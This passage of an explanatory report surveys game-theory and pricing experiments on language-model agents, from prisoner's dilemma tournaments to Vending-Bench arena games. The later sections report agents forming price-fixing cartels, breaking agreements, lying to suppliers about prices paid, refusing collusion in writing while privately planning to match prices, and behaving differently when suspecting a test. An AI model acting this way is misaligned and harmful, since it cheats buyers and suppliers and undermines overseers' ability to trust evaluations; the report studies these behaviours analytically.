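| 5 | C, D | 0, 5 | C, C | 3, 3 |
| 6 | D, C | 5, 0 | C, C | 3, 3 |
| Total | | 18, 13 | | 20, 15 |

Without forgiveness, the players take turns retaliating and average 2.5 points a round instead of 3. They do even worse if a second mistake leads both to defect in the same round, because each then copies the other's defection until one of them cooperates by mistake.

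Generous tit-for-tat forgives defections at random, 10% of the time in the version Payne and Alloui-Cros used. At that rate, two such players retaliate nine times on average before one of them lets a defection pass. If they forgave a third of defections, they would retaliate only twice. If they forgave more than a third, even a perfectly patient partner would profit from defecting, because a single defection gains 2 points and each retaliation takes 3 points from the defector in the next round. Win-stay, lose-shift, which Q-learners often learned in the two-price market, recovers from a single mistake faster, after one round of mutual defection.

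### GPT-4 after a single defection

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, Claude 2 and Llama 2 in games of ten rounds. In its prisoner's dilemma, each player got 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected, and a player who defected while the other cooperated got 10. One scripted partner defected in the first round and cooperated in all the others. GPT-4 cooperated with that partner in the first round and defected in every round after that.

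Akata and colleagues call this unforgiving, but it also earned GPT-4 more points. The scripted partner never retaliated, so GPT-4 scored 90 points by defecting in the last nine rounds, compared with the 72 it would have scored by forgiving at once. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance that the partner would defect only once, it defected from the start, which looks more like exploitation than a grudge. The players also knew the number of rounds, so constant defection was the equilibrium by the unravelling argument. However, GPT-4 started cooperating again when the prompt mentioned that the other player might make mistakes.

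GPT-4 did worse when success required taking turns. In a game called Battle of the Sexes, two players score only if they choose the same option. One option gives the first player 10 points and the second player 7, and the other option reverses this. Against a partner that alternated between the two, GPT-4 always chose the option worth 10 to itself, so it scored only every other round and averaged 5 points per round. Alternating would have averaged 8.5. When asked to predict the partner's moves, GPT-4 predicted the alternation correctly from round 5 but still didn't alternate itself. It began to do so when the prompt had it predict the partner's move before choosing its own. In games with 195 people, this change also improved coordination and slightly increased mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, although people's scores in the prisoner's dilemma stayed about the same.

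### How models respond when a match may end sooner

GPT-4 didn't adjust its play when Akata and colleagues varied the chance that the game would continue. Payne and Alloui-Cros examined this more closely with newer models. Each of their tournaments included ten classic strategies and two language models, and began with two copies of each, for 24 players in total. After each phase, high-scoring strategies gained copies and low-scoring ones lost them. The models' prompt included the payoffs, the history of the match, the probability that it would end after each round, and an instruction to maximise their total score.

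That probability acts like a discount factor. With these payoffs, the critical value from the trigger-strategy condition is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1), or 0.50. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium when a match has a 10% or 25% chance of ending after each round, but not when it has a 75% chance. The middle columns of the table show a player's expected score in a match against tit-for-tat.

| Chance of ending | Always cooperate | Always defect | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
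|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.7 | 13.6 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 12.0 | 8.0 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 4.0 | 5.3 | 2% | 96% |

Google's Gemini stopped cooperating when matches were likely to end too soon for future rounds to matter, as the theory predicts, but OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated even more. In the tournament where matches had a 75% chance of ending after each round, GPT-4o mini died out while Gemini grew from 2 copies to 16. One of GPT-4o mini's explanations mentioned the 75% chance but proposed cooperating anyway because this "could foster trust". Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku played only in a separate tournament with a 10% chance of matches ending after each round, where it cooperated 96% of the time, so its response to shorter matches is unknown.

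In that tournament, the models differed most in how they treated a partner that had just exploited them. Claude cooperated in the next round 63% of the time, GPT-4o mini 47% and Gemini 9%. Claude's forgiveness did little harm to its results, and it finished with 5 of the 20 places, compared with 6 for Gemini and 3 for GPT-4o mini. However, each tournament ran only once, and a model's cooperation rate depends partly on the other players.

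Later studies disagree about whether language models cooperate more when future rounds matter more. *CoopEval* (2026) found that changing the probability of another round made no difference to cooperation in ordinary repeated games. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) used a donation game, in which players decide whether to help others at a cost to themselves. It found that most models, especially reasoning models, cooperated more when the discount factor was higher. A related test is to change partners between rounds, which prevents direct retaliation. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people's cooperation fell from 56.1% with fixed partners to 28.5% with changing ones. No model's cooperation fell by more than about five percentage points, and two models cooperated more with changing partners.

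### Current models

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models. The figures below show how often four of them cooperated in ten types of game, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma. The final-round figures come from ten-round games whose length the models knew.

| Model | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | In the final round |
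|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | under 2.7% |

Affonso likens Claude to tit-for-tat and the Gemini models to a trigger strategy that never forgives. The middle column can't support that distinction, because both strategies defect in the round after a defection. They differ in how they respond once the partner cooperates again. Akata and colleagues tested this directly with a partner that defected once and then cooperated.

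The final round separates the models more clearly. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round 9 and then always defected, while Claude often kept cooperating when it had nothing left to gain. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng et al., 2026) found a similar split over 20 rounds. Against a generous scripted partner, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated in the last round and GPT-5.2 always defected, while Gemini 3's choice depended partly on the partner's stated reputation. GPT-5.2 had mostly cooperated until then, so it acted on the known ending only in the last round. The three models cooperated 91% of the time on average with the generous partner and 18% with an extortionate one, which cooperated only enough to keep the other player trying. The models often named tit-for-tat in their explanations, though de Melo and colleagues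 caution that such explanations may be rationalisations.

These habits don't carry over reliably from one version of a model to the next. In Affonso's games, the cooperation rate fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over several generations of Google's Flash models. OpenAI's larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. The comparison between larger and smaller models is rough, because the leading models played only scripted opponents and faced each one once, while the smaller models also played one another.

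Mistakes still damage cooperation among newer models. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, had four models write aggressive, neutral and cooperative strategies in advance. Equal numbers of each type then competed, and more successful types replaced weaker ones until a single type remained. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a standard prompt, aggressive strategies took over in 2% of runs without mistakes and 24% when each move had a 10% chance of being reversed. Mistakes increased the share of runs that aggressive strategies took over for all twelve combinations of model and prompt, although this share passed the one-third expected by chance in only three.

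Players need to guess less when they can explain their moves to each other. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026), agents whose moves sometimes went wrong played like strict versions of tit-for-tat when they couldn't communicate. After a round of mutual defection, they returned to cooperation 9% of the time. When they could exchange messages, this rose to 22%.

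### Identical agents that defect together

Communication doesn't always help agents cooperate. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which agents could talk to each other, but they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which sharply reduced their rewards. Anthropic's explanation is that agents differ only in their model, surrounding software and context, so when these match, they tend to make the same choice even when they have many options. In another Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents working on a shared software project independently chose the same name for their branch of the code.

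Simultaneous defection is worse for tit-for-tat players than a mistake by one of them. Each sees that the other defected, so both keep defecting and earn 1 point a round, instead of the 2.5 they would average after a single mistake. Players using generous tit-for-tat would also struggle, because if only one of them forgives, they start alternating retaliation. Two players using win-stay, lose-shift would both return to cooperation in the next round. Anthropic doesn't report how often its agents defected together or whether they recovered, so the observation shows a possible failure but not how common it is.

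### From two moves to many prices

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) used a game closer to a real market. Two agents running Google's Gemini Pro chose how much to produce, and each earned its own quantity multiplied by the difference between 15 and their combined output. Competition leads each to produce 5 units and earn 25. If both restrict output to 3.75, each earns about 28. In one run, the agents started at 5 and reached 3.75 by round 5 through a series of concessions.

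The researchers then raised one firm's output to 5.625, its most profitable deviation, and the other agent raised its own from 3.75 to 5. When they cut the first firm's output to 2.5 as a kind of apology, the other agent went back to 3.75. Yao and colleagues describe this as tit-for-tat. But a firm that cared only about current profit would produce 4.69 against a rival producing 5.625, so that motive could explain three-quarters of the increase. The agents may also have been following instructions, since the prompt that Yao and colleagues print for a related bidding game includes advice to punish a rival that exploits them.

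The same problem arises with prices, so Tran and Yu had to compare the size of GPT-5.2's response with an ordinary competitor's. A seller can also match half of a price cut or undercut it, while a player in the prisoner's dilemma can only cooperate or defect.

A price cut may also reflect lower costs rather than hostility. If one seller's unit cost in the test market falls by 0.10, its competitive price falls by about 0.06. A rival that treated this as a defection could start a price war although nobody had cheated. But sellers can't forgive every bad period when prices are hidden and demand is uncertain, because that would make secret undercutting profitable. When several of Yao and colleagues' agents competed and could see only total output, which was less information than they were used to, they behaved erratically, even though the total was all they needed to work out their most profitable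 quantity.

Forgiveness between sellers hurts their customers, because sellers that forgive an accidental price cut quickly return to the high price instead of continuing to charge less. A model's record in the prisoner's dilemma is a poor guide to whether it will keep prices high. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated in more than half of its moves in Affonso's games, but in pricing experiments by Bichler and colleagues, two copies of it charged close to the monopoly price when the market's history was presented one way and competed when it was presented another way.

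## Agreements, threats and betrayal when sellers can talk

In most of the pricing experiments described so far, agents could influence each other only through their prices. Agents that can also send messages can propose a price to each other. Language models do this readily, often without being told to coordinate, but they don't always keep their agreements.

### What a promise is worth

Economists call a message "cheap talk" if sending it has no direct effect on the sender's profits and doesn't commit the sender to anything. A promise to keep prices high is cheap talk because no court will enforce a price-fixing agreement.

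Suppose two sellers in the standard test market can talk before a single period in which each charges either 1.92 or 1.47. One of them promises to charge 1.92. If it plans to keep the promise, it will earn 0.34 if its rival also charges 1.92 and 0.12 if its rival charges 1.47. If it plans to break the promise and charge 1.47, it will earn 0.37 or 0.22 in the same two cases. Either way it earns more when its rival charges 1.92, so an honest seller and a dishonest one would both make the promise. The rival therefore learns nothing from it, and both charge 1.47, as they would have without talking.

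Talk is more useful in a repeated market, where patient sellers can sustain many prices and have to settle on one. Suppose one seller aims for a price of 1.92 and the other for 1.70. The first earns 0.22 per period, no more than it would under competition, and it can't tell whether its rival is cheating or aiming for a lower price. A single message can resolve the confusion, and both sellers gain if they then charge the same high price.

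Messages can also help sellers work out whether a rival is to blame for a bad period. A seller whose costs have fallen can explain its lower price before a rival treats the cut as an attack. When prices are hidden, sellers can compare sales figures to tell whether demand fell or somebody cheated. But a cheat would report poor sales too, so the figures help only if the others can check them.

Sellers that can talk still need the threat of punishment, because a promise doesn't make a price cut less profitable. Talk can even weaken that threat if sellers use it to call off a price war, which was Farrell and Maskin's objection. It also helps a dishonest seller, which can persuade its rival to charge a high price and then undercut it.

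### Price floors by the third round

Anthropic ran a version of Bertrand's market with three to eight language-model agents that paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise their own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately, and by round 3 they had explicitly agreed on price floors. In the first round, one agent pointed out that they all paid 10 wholesale, so "a price war just burns everyone's margin". It also offered to coordinate "who covers which niches", which would divide the market much as Lin and colleagues' GPT-4.1 agents did without exchanging messages.

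In theory, large groups find collusion hard, and sellers who can't exchange messages also have to guess what price the others have in mind. With a private channel they no longer have to guess, but they are still tempted to undercut each other. Anthropic doesn't report whether the agents kept to their price floors, so the game shows how quickly they agree but not how long an agreement lasts.

Anthropic then removed all direct communication. The agents could still see one another's prices on a public listings board, and they matched those prices to the penny. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but matching alone is weak evidence of it, because competing sellers in Bertrand's market also end up charging identical prices, at or just above cost. Anthropic doesn't say how far the agents' prices were above the cost of 10.

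Similarity between the agents may explain some of the matching. Anthropic presents the game as another case of near-identical agents acting alike. Such agents could arrive at the same price without watching one another, as the UCB learners of Hansen and colleagues did. Forcing one agent to cut its price would help show whether the others were responding to it, because agents that match prices only because they are similar wouldn't necessarily follow the cut.

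### Deals over a chat channel

*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a project on the web forum LessWrong, tested 13 models in a trading game. Each game had three buyers, three sellers and eight rounds. Sellers submitted the lowest price they would accept (the ask) and buyers the highest price they would pay (the bid), without seeing one another's current offers. When the market matched a bid with an ask, the sale price was halfway between the two. The agents could message one another privately or stay silent, and the prompt contained no suggestions for how to use the messages.

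Sellers running on every model proposed minimum asks to one another. Some also took turns making the sale. In one game, an agent running on OpenAI's o4-mini announced an ask of 79, told another seller to ask at least 80 so that its own offer would be matched, and promised to rotate in the next round. Rotation shares the profit without payments between sellers, but the seller that goes second has to trust the first to keep its promise after it has been paid.

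Another model, OpenAI's o3, read the records and gave each agent's conduct an "illegality score" out of 10. The share of games scoring at least 7 ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4, both made by xAI. It was 36% for Claude Opus 4 and 51% for o3 itself.

When the project stopped sellers from messaging each other, some agents made deals with buyers instead. Claude Opus 4 told a buyer, "I'll ask 40, you bid 64, clearing at 52." The low ask undercuts the other sellers and the high bid outbids the other buyers, so the two are likely to be matched at a moderate price, at the expense of everyone else in the market. The judge gave that game 9 out of 10, although it is normal for a seller and a buyer to agree on a price outside a sealed-bid market.

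These scores measure what agents wrote, and the project doesn't compare prices in these games with prices in games without messages. Some messages suggest that agreements were failing, such as a complaint that one seller's aggressive pricing was hurting the rest and a request for "firmer commitment" to asks of 85 or more. The prompt may also have made collusion more likely, because it described each agent as purely an execution algorithm and assigned risk checks to another system. An agent could therefore have assumed that somebody else was responsible for legal compliance.

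### A year of selling drinks

In Vending-Bench Arena, a test by the company Andon Labs, AI agents run competing vending machines at the same location. *Vending-Bench 2* describes the single-player game on which the test is based. Each agent starts with $500 and runs its machine for a simulated year. It searches the internet for wholesalers, negotiates with them by email, stocks the machine, sets prices and pays a daily fee of $2. Sales depend on price, weather, season and the day of the week. The agents may trade and cooperate with one another, but Andon Labs scores each one on its own money.

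*Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, gives further details of the games that Andon Labs published in July 2026. The agents emailed one another under human names. They knew their competitors were AI models, but not which model was behind which name. They could also email their "management", which always replied that it had received the report and might or might not act on it. Management never stepped in, so nobody enforced the agents' agreements or punished them for making one.

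Futurism reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, an early contestant, organised a cartel that fixed prices, including $3 for water. In May 2026, Opus 4.8 still took part in cartels, but less than earlier models did, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

The next model, Claude Fable 5, was more active. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers five games in which the model competed with Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Fable 5 initiated every cartel. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to collude, and GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, and the share about coordination was more than twice as high. It still finished behind both competitors.

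Fable 5 did not reliably follow its stated principles. In one game it ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered proposing a price agreement to a rival and noted that this could pass as "market stabilization". NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* describes Fable 5 refusing in writing to join a cartel while privately planning to match its competitors' prices. Matching prices without an agreement can have the same effect on buyers and leaves no written evidence of collusion.

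### A floor of $2.15

In the games published in July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol competed with Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. All three were paying $1.50 for a bottled drink. As Reece (2026) recounts from the TechCrunch report, Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15 and promised that they would all sell out at a profit within a couple of days. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its price to $2.14.

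An invented example shows why it was worth breaking a promise for the extra cent. Suppose 90 customers a day buy from the cheapest machine and split equally between the machines when prices are the same.

| | Sol's price | Rivals' price | Sol's daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three keep the agreement | $2.15 | $2.15 | $19.50 |
| Sol undercuts | $2.14 | $2.15 | $57.60 |
| Both rivals match the cut | $2.14 | $2.14 | $19.20 |
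| Both rivals charge what they pay | $2.14 | $1.50 | $0 |

Sol gains $38.10 on the first day of its price cut. If its rivals match its price from the next day on, Sol loses only 30 cents a day compared with the original agreement, so it takes 127 days of matching to cancel the gain. If they sell at cost, it takes two days, though each rival also gives up $19.50 a day. An agreement like this needs a harsher response than matching, and Sol's proposal, as reported, didn't include one.

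According to Сизов, Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. The next day it sent Sol an angry email accusing it of manipulation, but said it wouldn't report Sol to head office because undercutting was competition, not fraud. It then lowered its price to $2.14. This was a mild response, since a seller of identical goods that cared only about that day's profit would have charged $2.13 and taken all the customers. Sol still complained to management that Opus 5 had broken the agreement and asked for it to be fined or disqualified.

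Opus 5's view was closer to the law than Sol's, because it was the written price floor that was illegal, not the undercutting. The betrayal also saved buyers money, though only a cent a bottle.

### Truces that one side had already left

Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its arena games, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The Japanese news site TechFeed, which also draws on the TechCrunch report, gives Andon Labs' count of broken agreements as 11 for Opus 5, two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. A model that makes more agreements has more to break, so these counts don't show that Opus 5 broke the largest share of its agreements. But its record does show that a model can readily form cartels and also readily cheat on them.

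In one case, Opus 5 abandoned an agreement with Kimi K3 and didn't tell Kimi K3 for a week, during which both of Kimi K3's competitors undercut it. Cheating is much more profitable when the response is delayed. In the example with 90 customers, a seller that cuts its price gains $267 if nobody responds for a week, and its rivals would have to sell at cost for 14 days to cancel that gain.

An agent that believes what others tell it is easy to exploit in this way. Anthropic tested how well its own models handle dishonest sources in a task unrelated to pricing. An agent chose between options, such as two routes, based on reports from four scripted scouts, one of whom lied at a fixed rate. The agent received no warning, but the reports overlapped, so it could eventually catch the liar in a contradiction. At higher rates of lying, Claude Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while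 the Sonnet models fell to 62%. A seller can discover a broken promise more easily because its sales drop, but it may need time to rule out bad weather or a slow season.

Anthropic observes that agents currently enter a market with "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to". The arena is an extreme case because its pseudonyms stop an agent from learning how a competitor behaved in earlier games, and its management ignores complaints. The game also has a known last day, so by the unravelling argument, selfish and fully rational sellers would never keep an agreement. This argument explains the betrayals better than it explains why the other agents agreed in the first place.

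### Supplying a rival in order to control it

Opus 5 also gave its competitors a financial reason to keep to a pricing agreement. It started wholesaling without being told to and, TechFeed reports, offered them bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. Andon Labs had seen Fable 5 make a similar plan to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer, which it described as "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain".

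Unlike a promise, a conditional discount changes what a rival earns. Suppose the wholesaler charges a rival $1.35 a bottle instead of $1.50, as long as the rival keeps its retail price at $2.15. At 30 bottles a day, the discount saves the rival $4.50 a day. If the rival undercuts and gains $38.10 on the first day, the lost discount outweighs that gain after nine days.

The threat is much stronger if the rival has nowhere else to buy, because the wholesaler can then stop delivering altogether. With its machine empty, the rival loses its usual $19.50 a day, which wipes out the gain in two days. The wholesaler loses the income from supplying the rival but picks up its customers, and earns more from each at retail than at wholesale. In a price war, by contrast, every seller loses margin on every bottle. A threat is easier to believe when the one who carries it out profits from it, for the same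 reason that Farrell and Maskin favoured punishments that benefit the victim.

An investigator looking for collusion could easily miss this arrangement. Prices would be high and steady, no seller would need to start a price war, and the emails would look like ordinary supply terms.

### Models that turned collusion down

In September 2026, Andon Labs ran four arena games between Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7. None of the three colluded. According to Andon Labs, Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times.

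A model may refuse to fix prices and still deceive the companies it deals with. Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that a previous distributor had charged it the lower prices. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had caught lying to suppliers, and Grok 4.7 lied to both suppliers and competitors.

Andon Labs also ran each model alone, six times, which allows a rough comparison of final balances.

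| Model | Average alone | Average in the arena |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

Competition reduced each model's balance by 12% to 27%, far less than Bertrand's theory of price competition would suggest for three sellers in one place. Together, the three models ended with $26,554, which is 84% more than the best of them made alone. This may be because their machines stocked different products, or because three machines attracted more customers than one. The models may also have kept prices high without agreeing to, so buyers may not have paid competitive prices even though there was no cartel.

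The $11,182 balance often quoted for Opus 5 is a solo result. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) attributes it to competitive operation, which makes Opus 5's cartels look more profitable than anyone has shown them to be. A model evidently doesn't need to collude to win. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four September games without colluding, and GPT-5.5 finished ahead of Fable 5 without joining any of Fable 5's cartels.

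### Few games, one goal and a suspected test

Each arena result comes from only a handful of games, but some differences between models are unlikely to be luck. Opus 5 took part in cartels in all six of its games, and Opus 5.5 in none of its four. If the two were equally inclined to collude, that split would happen about once in 210 times. The evidence that Fable 5 colludes more than Opus 4.8 is weaker. In a separate set of business simulations, Andon Labs found that Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Two equally collusive models would differ by at least that much about one time in ten.

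The difference in opponents weakens this comparison more than the number of games does. Opus 5 played against GPT-5.6 Sol, which proposed a price floor, while Opus 5.5 played against two models that didn't collude. An agent has fewer chances to join a cartel if no other seller proposes one. Opus 5.5's thirty refusals suggest that it had opportunities, or at least thought of them. Still, a fair comparison would put both models against the same competitors.

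Some of the misconduct may reflect what Andon Labs asked for. In the solo version, Andon Labs tells the agent that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" and doesn't mention the law or fair dealing. A person given the same instruction might also conclude that any tactic was allowed. But GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 were both under pressure to make money, and only one of them proposed cartels, so the goal can't explain that difference. Still, a prompt that also told agents to obey competition law might well have reduced collusion overall.

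Results are harder to interpret when models suspect they are in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned at one point that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". A model that thinks nobody will be hurt may collude in a test but behave better in a real shop. It is also possible that a model refuses to collude in a test because it thinks it is being examined and wants to look good, then behaves worse in a real shop. Opus 5.5's refusals could be sincere or could be an attempt to look good, and we can't tell which from its arena record alone.

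In the newest result, from November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 played the solo version and not only suspected a test but remembered reading the paper about it, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on a post by Andon Labs. It recalled that every product had a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. It suspected a trap when a supplier went out of business, and treated customers' complaints as exam questions. It placed only small orders, bargained weakly and came 12th. The run had no competitors, so it provides no evidence about collusion, but a model that treats complaints as exam questions may well treat a rival's offer of a cartel the same way.

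Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson replies that people can tell a video game from real life, but nobody has established that AI models can reliably tell a benchmark from a real business. TechFeed contrasts the arena results with Anthropic's own assessment, published days earlier, in which Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among the company's recent models. Anthropic used standard audits, while the arena had the model compete for a year against rivals it could email, under a management that never intervened.

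## What moves agents towards cooperation or aggression

The same model can hold prices high in one experiment and compete in another. To find out why, researchers have to change one condition and keep the rest of the market fixed.

### The number of sellers

In theory, each extra seller makes collusion harder to sustain, and Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners earned less as their number grew. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) put two to five copies of an open-weight reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, in the standard test market. They ran each market size ten times, ending a run once all prices had stayed within 5% of one another for 100 periods, or after 1,000 periods. The benchmarks and critical discount factors below follow from the demand formula.

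| Sellers | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Critical discount factor | Average price | Price index | Periods until the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.93 | 0.39 | 1.80 | 0.73 | 195 |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 0.49 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 208 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 0.56 | 1.63 | 0.42 | 542 |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 0.62 | 1.51 | 0.26 | 1,000 |

In markets with five sellers, the lowest price on offer in the final period averaged 1.51. Keppo and colleagues put this only 3% above the competitive level because they compare every market with the two-seller competitive price of 1.47. It is 15% above the five-seller competitive price, and even that is an underestimate because it counts only the lowest price on offer. Five sellers therefore competed harder than two, but their prices stayed above the competitive level.

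The fall probably happened because the agents had more trouble settling on a common price. Weaker incentives don't explain it. The agents' prompt gave them a discount factor of 0.95, well above the critical level in every row, so the monopoly price was sustainable even with five sellers. The three-seller result may be partly luck, because 2.00 is both the monopoly price in that market and a round number that is easy to agree on. Some of the models that Tran and Yu trained also settled on 2.00, even though it was above the monopoly price in their market.

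Results from other experiments differ on how many rivals it takes to restore competition. *Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion* found that language models colluded in small repeated auctions but returned to competitive behaviour as the number of bidders grew. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), however, five GPT-4 firms of different sizes chose how much to produce, and prices averaged 12% to 32% above the competitive level. The leading firms held back output, and the smallest firm gained the most, with profits more than twice the competitive level.

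### Patience

Punishment doesn't deter sellers that ignore the future, so they should compete. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners came close to competing when their discount factor was low. Keppo and colleagues wrote the discount factor into the prompt, setting it to 0.95 for patient agents and 0 for impatient ones. They ran each pairing ten times with DeepSeek-R1 and five times with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini.

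| Pair of sellers | Price index, DeepSeek-R1 | Price index, GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 0.73 | 1.86 |
| One patient, one impatient | 0.32 | 1.16 |
| Both impatient | 0.00 | −0.94 |
| Both patient, one can't see its rival's prices | 0.23 | 1.36 |
| Both patient, told to avoid collusion | not tested | −0.95 |

DeepSeek-R1 behaved much as theory predicts, whereas Fish and colleagues' vaguer instruction to prefer earlier profit had hardly changed GPT-4's prices.

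GPT-5-mini's prices moved in the same direction but much too far. Its patient pairs charged 2.31, a price at which two sellers earn barely more than they would by competing. Its impatient pairs charged 1.05, just above cost and far below the competitive price. The stated discount factor may therefore have changed this model's prices without making it weigh present against future profit correctly.

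DeepSeek pairs with one patient and one impatient seller charged 1.62, well above the competitive price, even though one impatient seller should be enough to rule out collusion because it would always cheat. In a representative run, the patient seller charged about 1.65 and the impatient one about 1.60. The impatient seller's best one-period reply to 1.65 is 1.55, so its high price was mostly a sensible response to its rival's high price and can be explained without any threat of punishment.

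### Seeing rivals' prices

Hiding prices makes cheating harder to detect, so it should make high prices harder to sustain. When Keppo and colleagues hid one seller's prices from the other, the price index for DeepSeek-R1 fell from 0.73 to 0.23. In a representative run, the seller that couldn't see its rival's prices settled at 1.60. The informed seller tried a higher price, got no response, and then undercut its rival at 1.55. Bichler and colleagues found that hiding both sellers' prices roughly halved the index when two copies of the same agent competed, but did not reliably do so when the agents had different designs.

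The size of this effect is surprising, because a seller in the test market can still detect cheating. Demand never changes, so if a seller keeps its price the same and its sales drop, its rival must have cut. Detection doesn't even need to be reliable. If a seller notices a cut with probability r and then competes forever, the critical discount factor for its rival becomes

(D − C) / (D − C + r(C − N))

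where C, D and N are again the profits from colluding, cheating and competing. For a rival with a discount factor of 0.95, cheating on the monopoly price fails to pay as long as the seller notices about 3.5% of cuts. The language models' prices probably fell because the agents couldn't see a price to match, and not because cheating had become profitable.

Reinforcement learners seem better able to keep prices high when information is limited. *By Fair Means or Foul* (2024) found that deep-learning agents still reached high prices when they had a limited view of their competitors' prices. *Impact of Price Inflation on Algorithmic Collusion Through Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) reports that earlier work showed Q-learners can sustain collusion under imperfect monitoring by using price wars of limited length, as in Green and Porter's model.

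### Booms and slumps

Rotemberg and Saloner's theory predicts that colluding sellers will lower their prices in booms, when undercutting is most tempting. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) found this pattern among Q-learners that could see the state of demand before setting prices. They kept prices relatively high in slumps but cut them in booms by more than the theory requires. Average boom prices were close to the competitive level and left almost no extra profit.

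Both sellers had to see the shock. If only one did, it lowered its price in a boom and the other treated the cut as cheating. The resulting price wars spread to slumps, and prices ended up low in booms and slumps alike. A seller with better forecasts than its rival could therefore start a price war without meaning to cheat.

The closest test of language models comes from Fish and colleagues, who added random variation to demand and found that GPT-4's prices stayed above the competitive level. Their agents did not know in advance whether demand would be strong, so the experiment doesn't show whether language models cut prices in booms.

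### Which models share the market

Sellers that can't talk have to guess one another's intentions, which should be easier when they all run on the same model. *Who Leads and Who Collects* tested this in a four-seller version of the test market, where the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05. The sellers ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash, each among its company's cheapest models, with reasoning turned off or set to its minimum. Each combination ran 20 times for 200 periods, and the figures below cover the last 50 periods. The third column gives the profit index a mixed market would have if it were an average of the markets in which all four sellers used the same model.

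| Sellers | Profit index | Average of same-model markets | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | – | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | – | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | – | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | – | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | 2.08 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | 1.82 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | 2.06 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | 1.56 |
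| Two Claude, two GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | 1.55 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 | 1.55 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 0.40 | 1.41 |

The four GPT sellers earned less than they would have by competing, but their customers didn't benefit. In 14 of 20 runs, prices drifted far above the monopoly level and drove buyers away. Four of the 20 all-Gemini runs failed in a similar way. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00, and in those four runs they all stayed there, earning less than half the competitive profit. In their notes, the sellers described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

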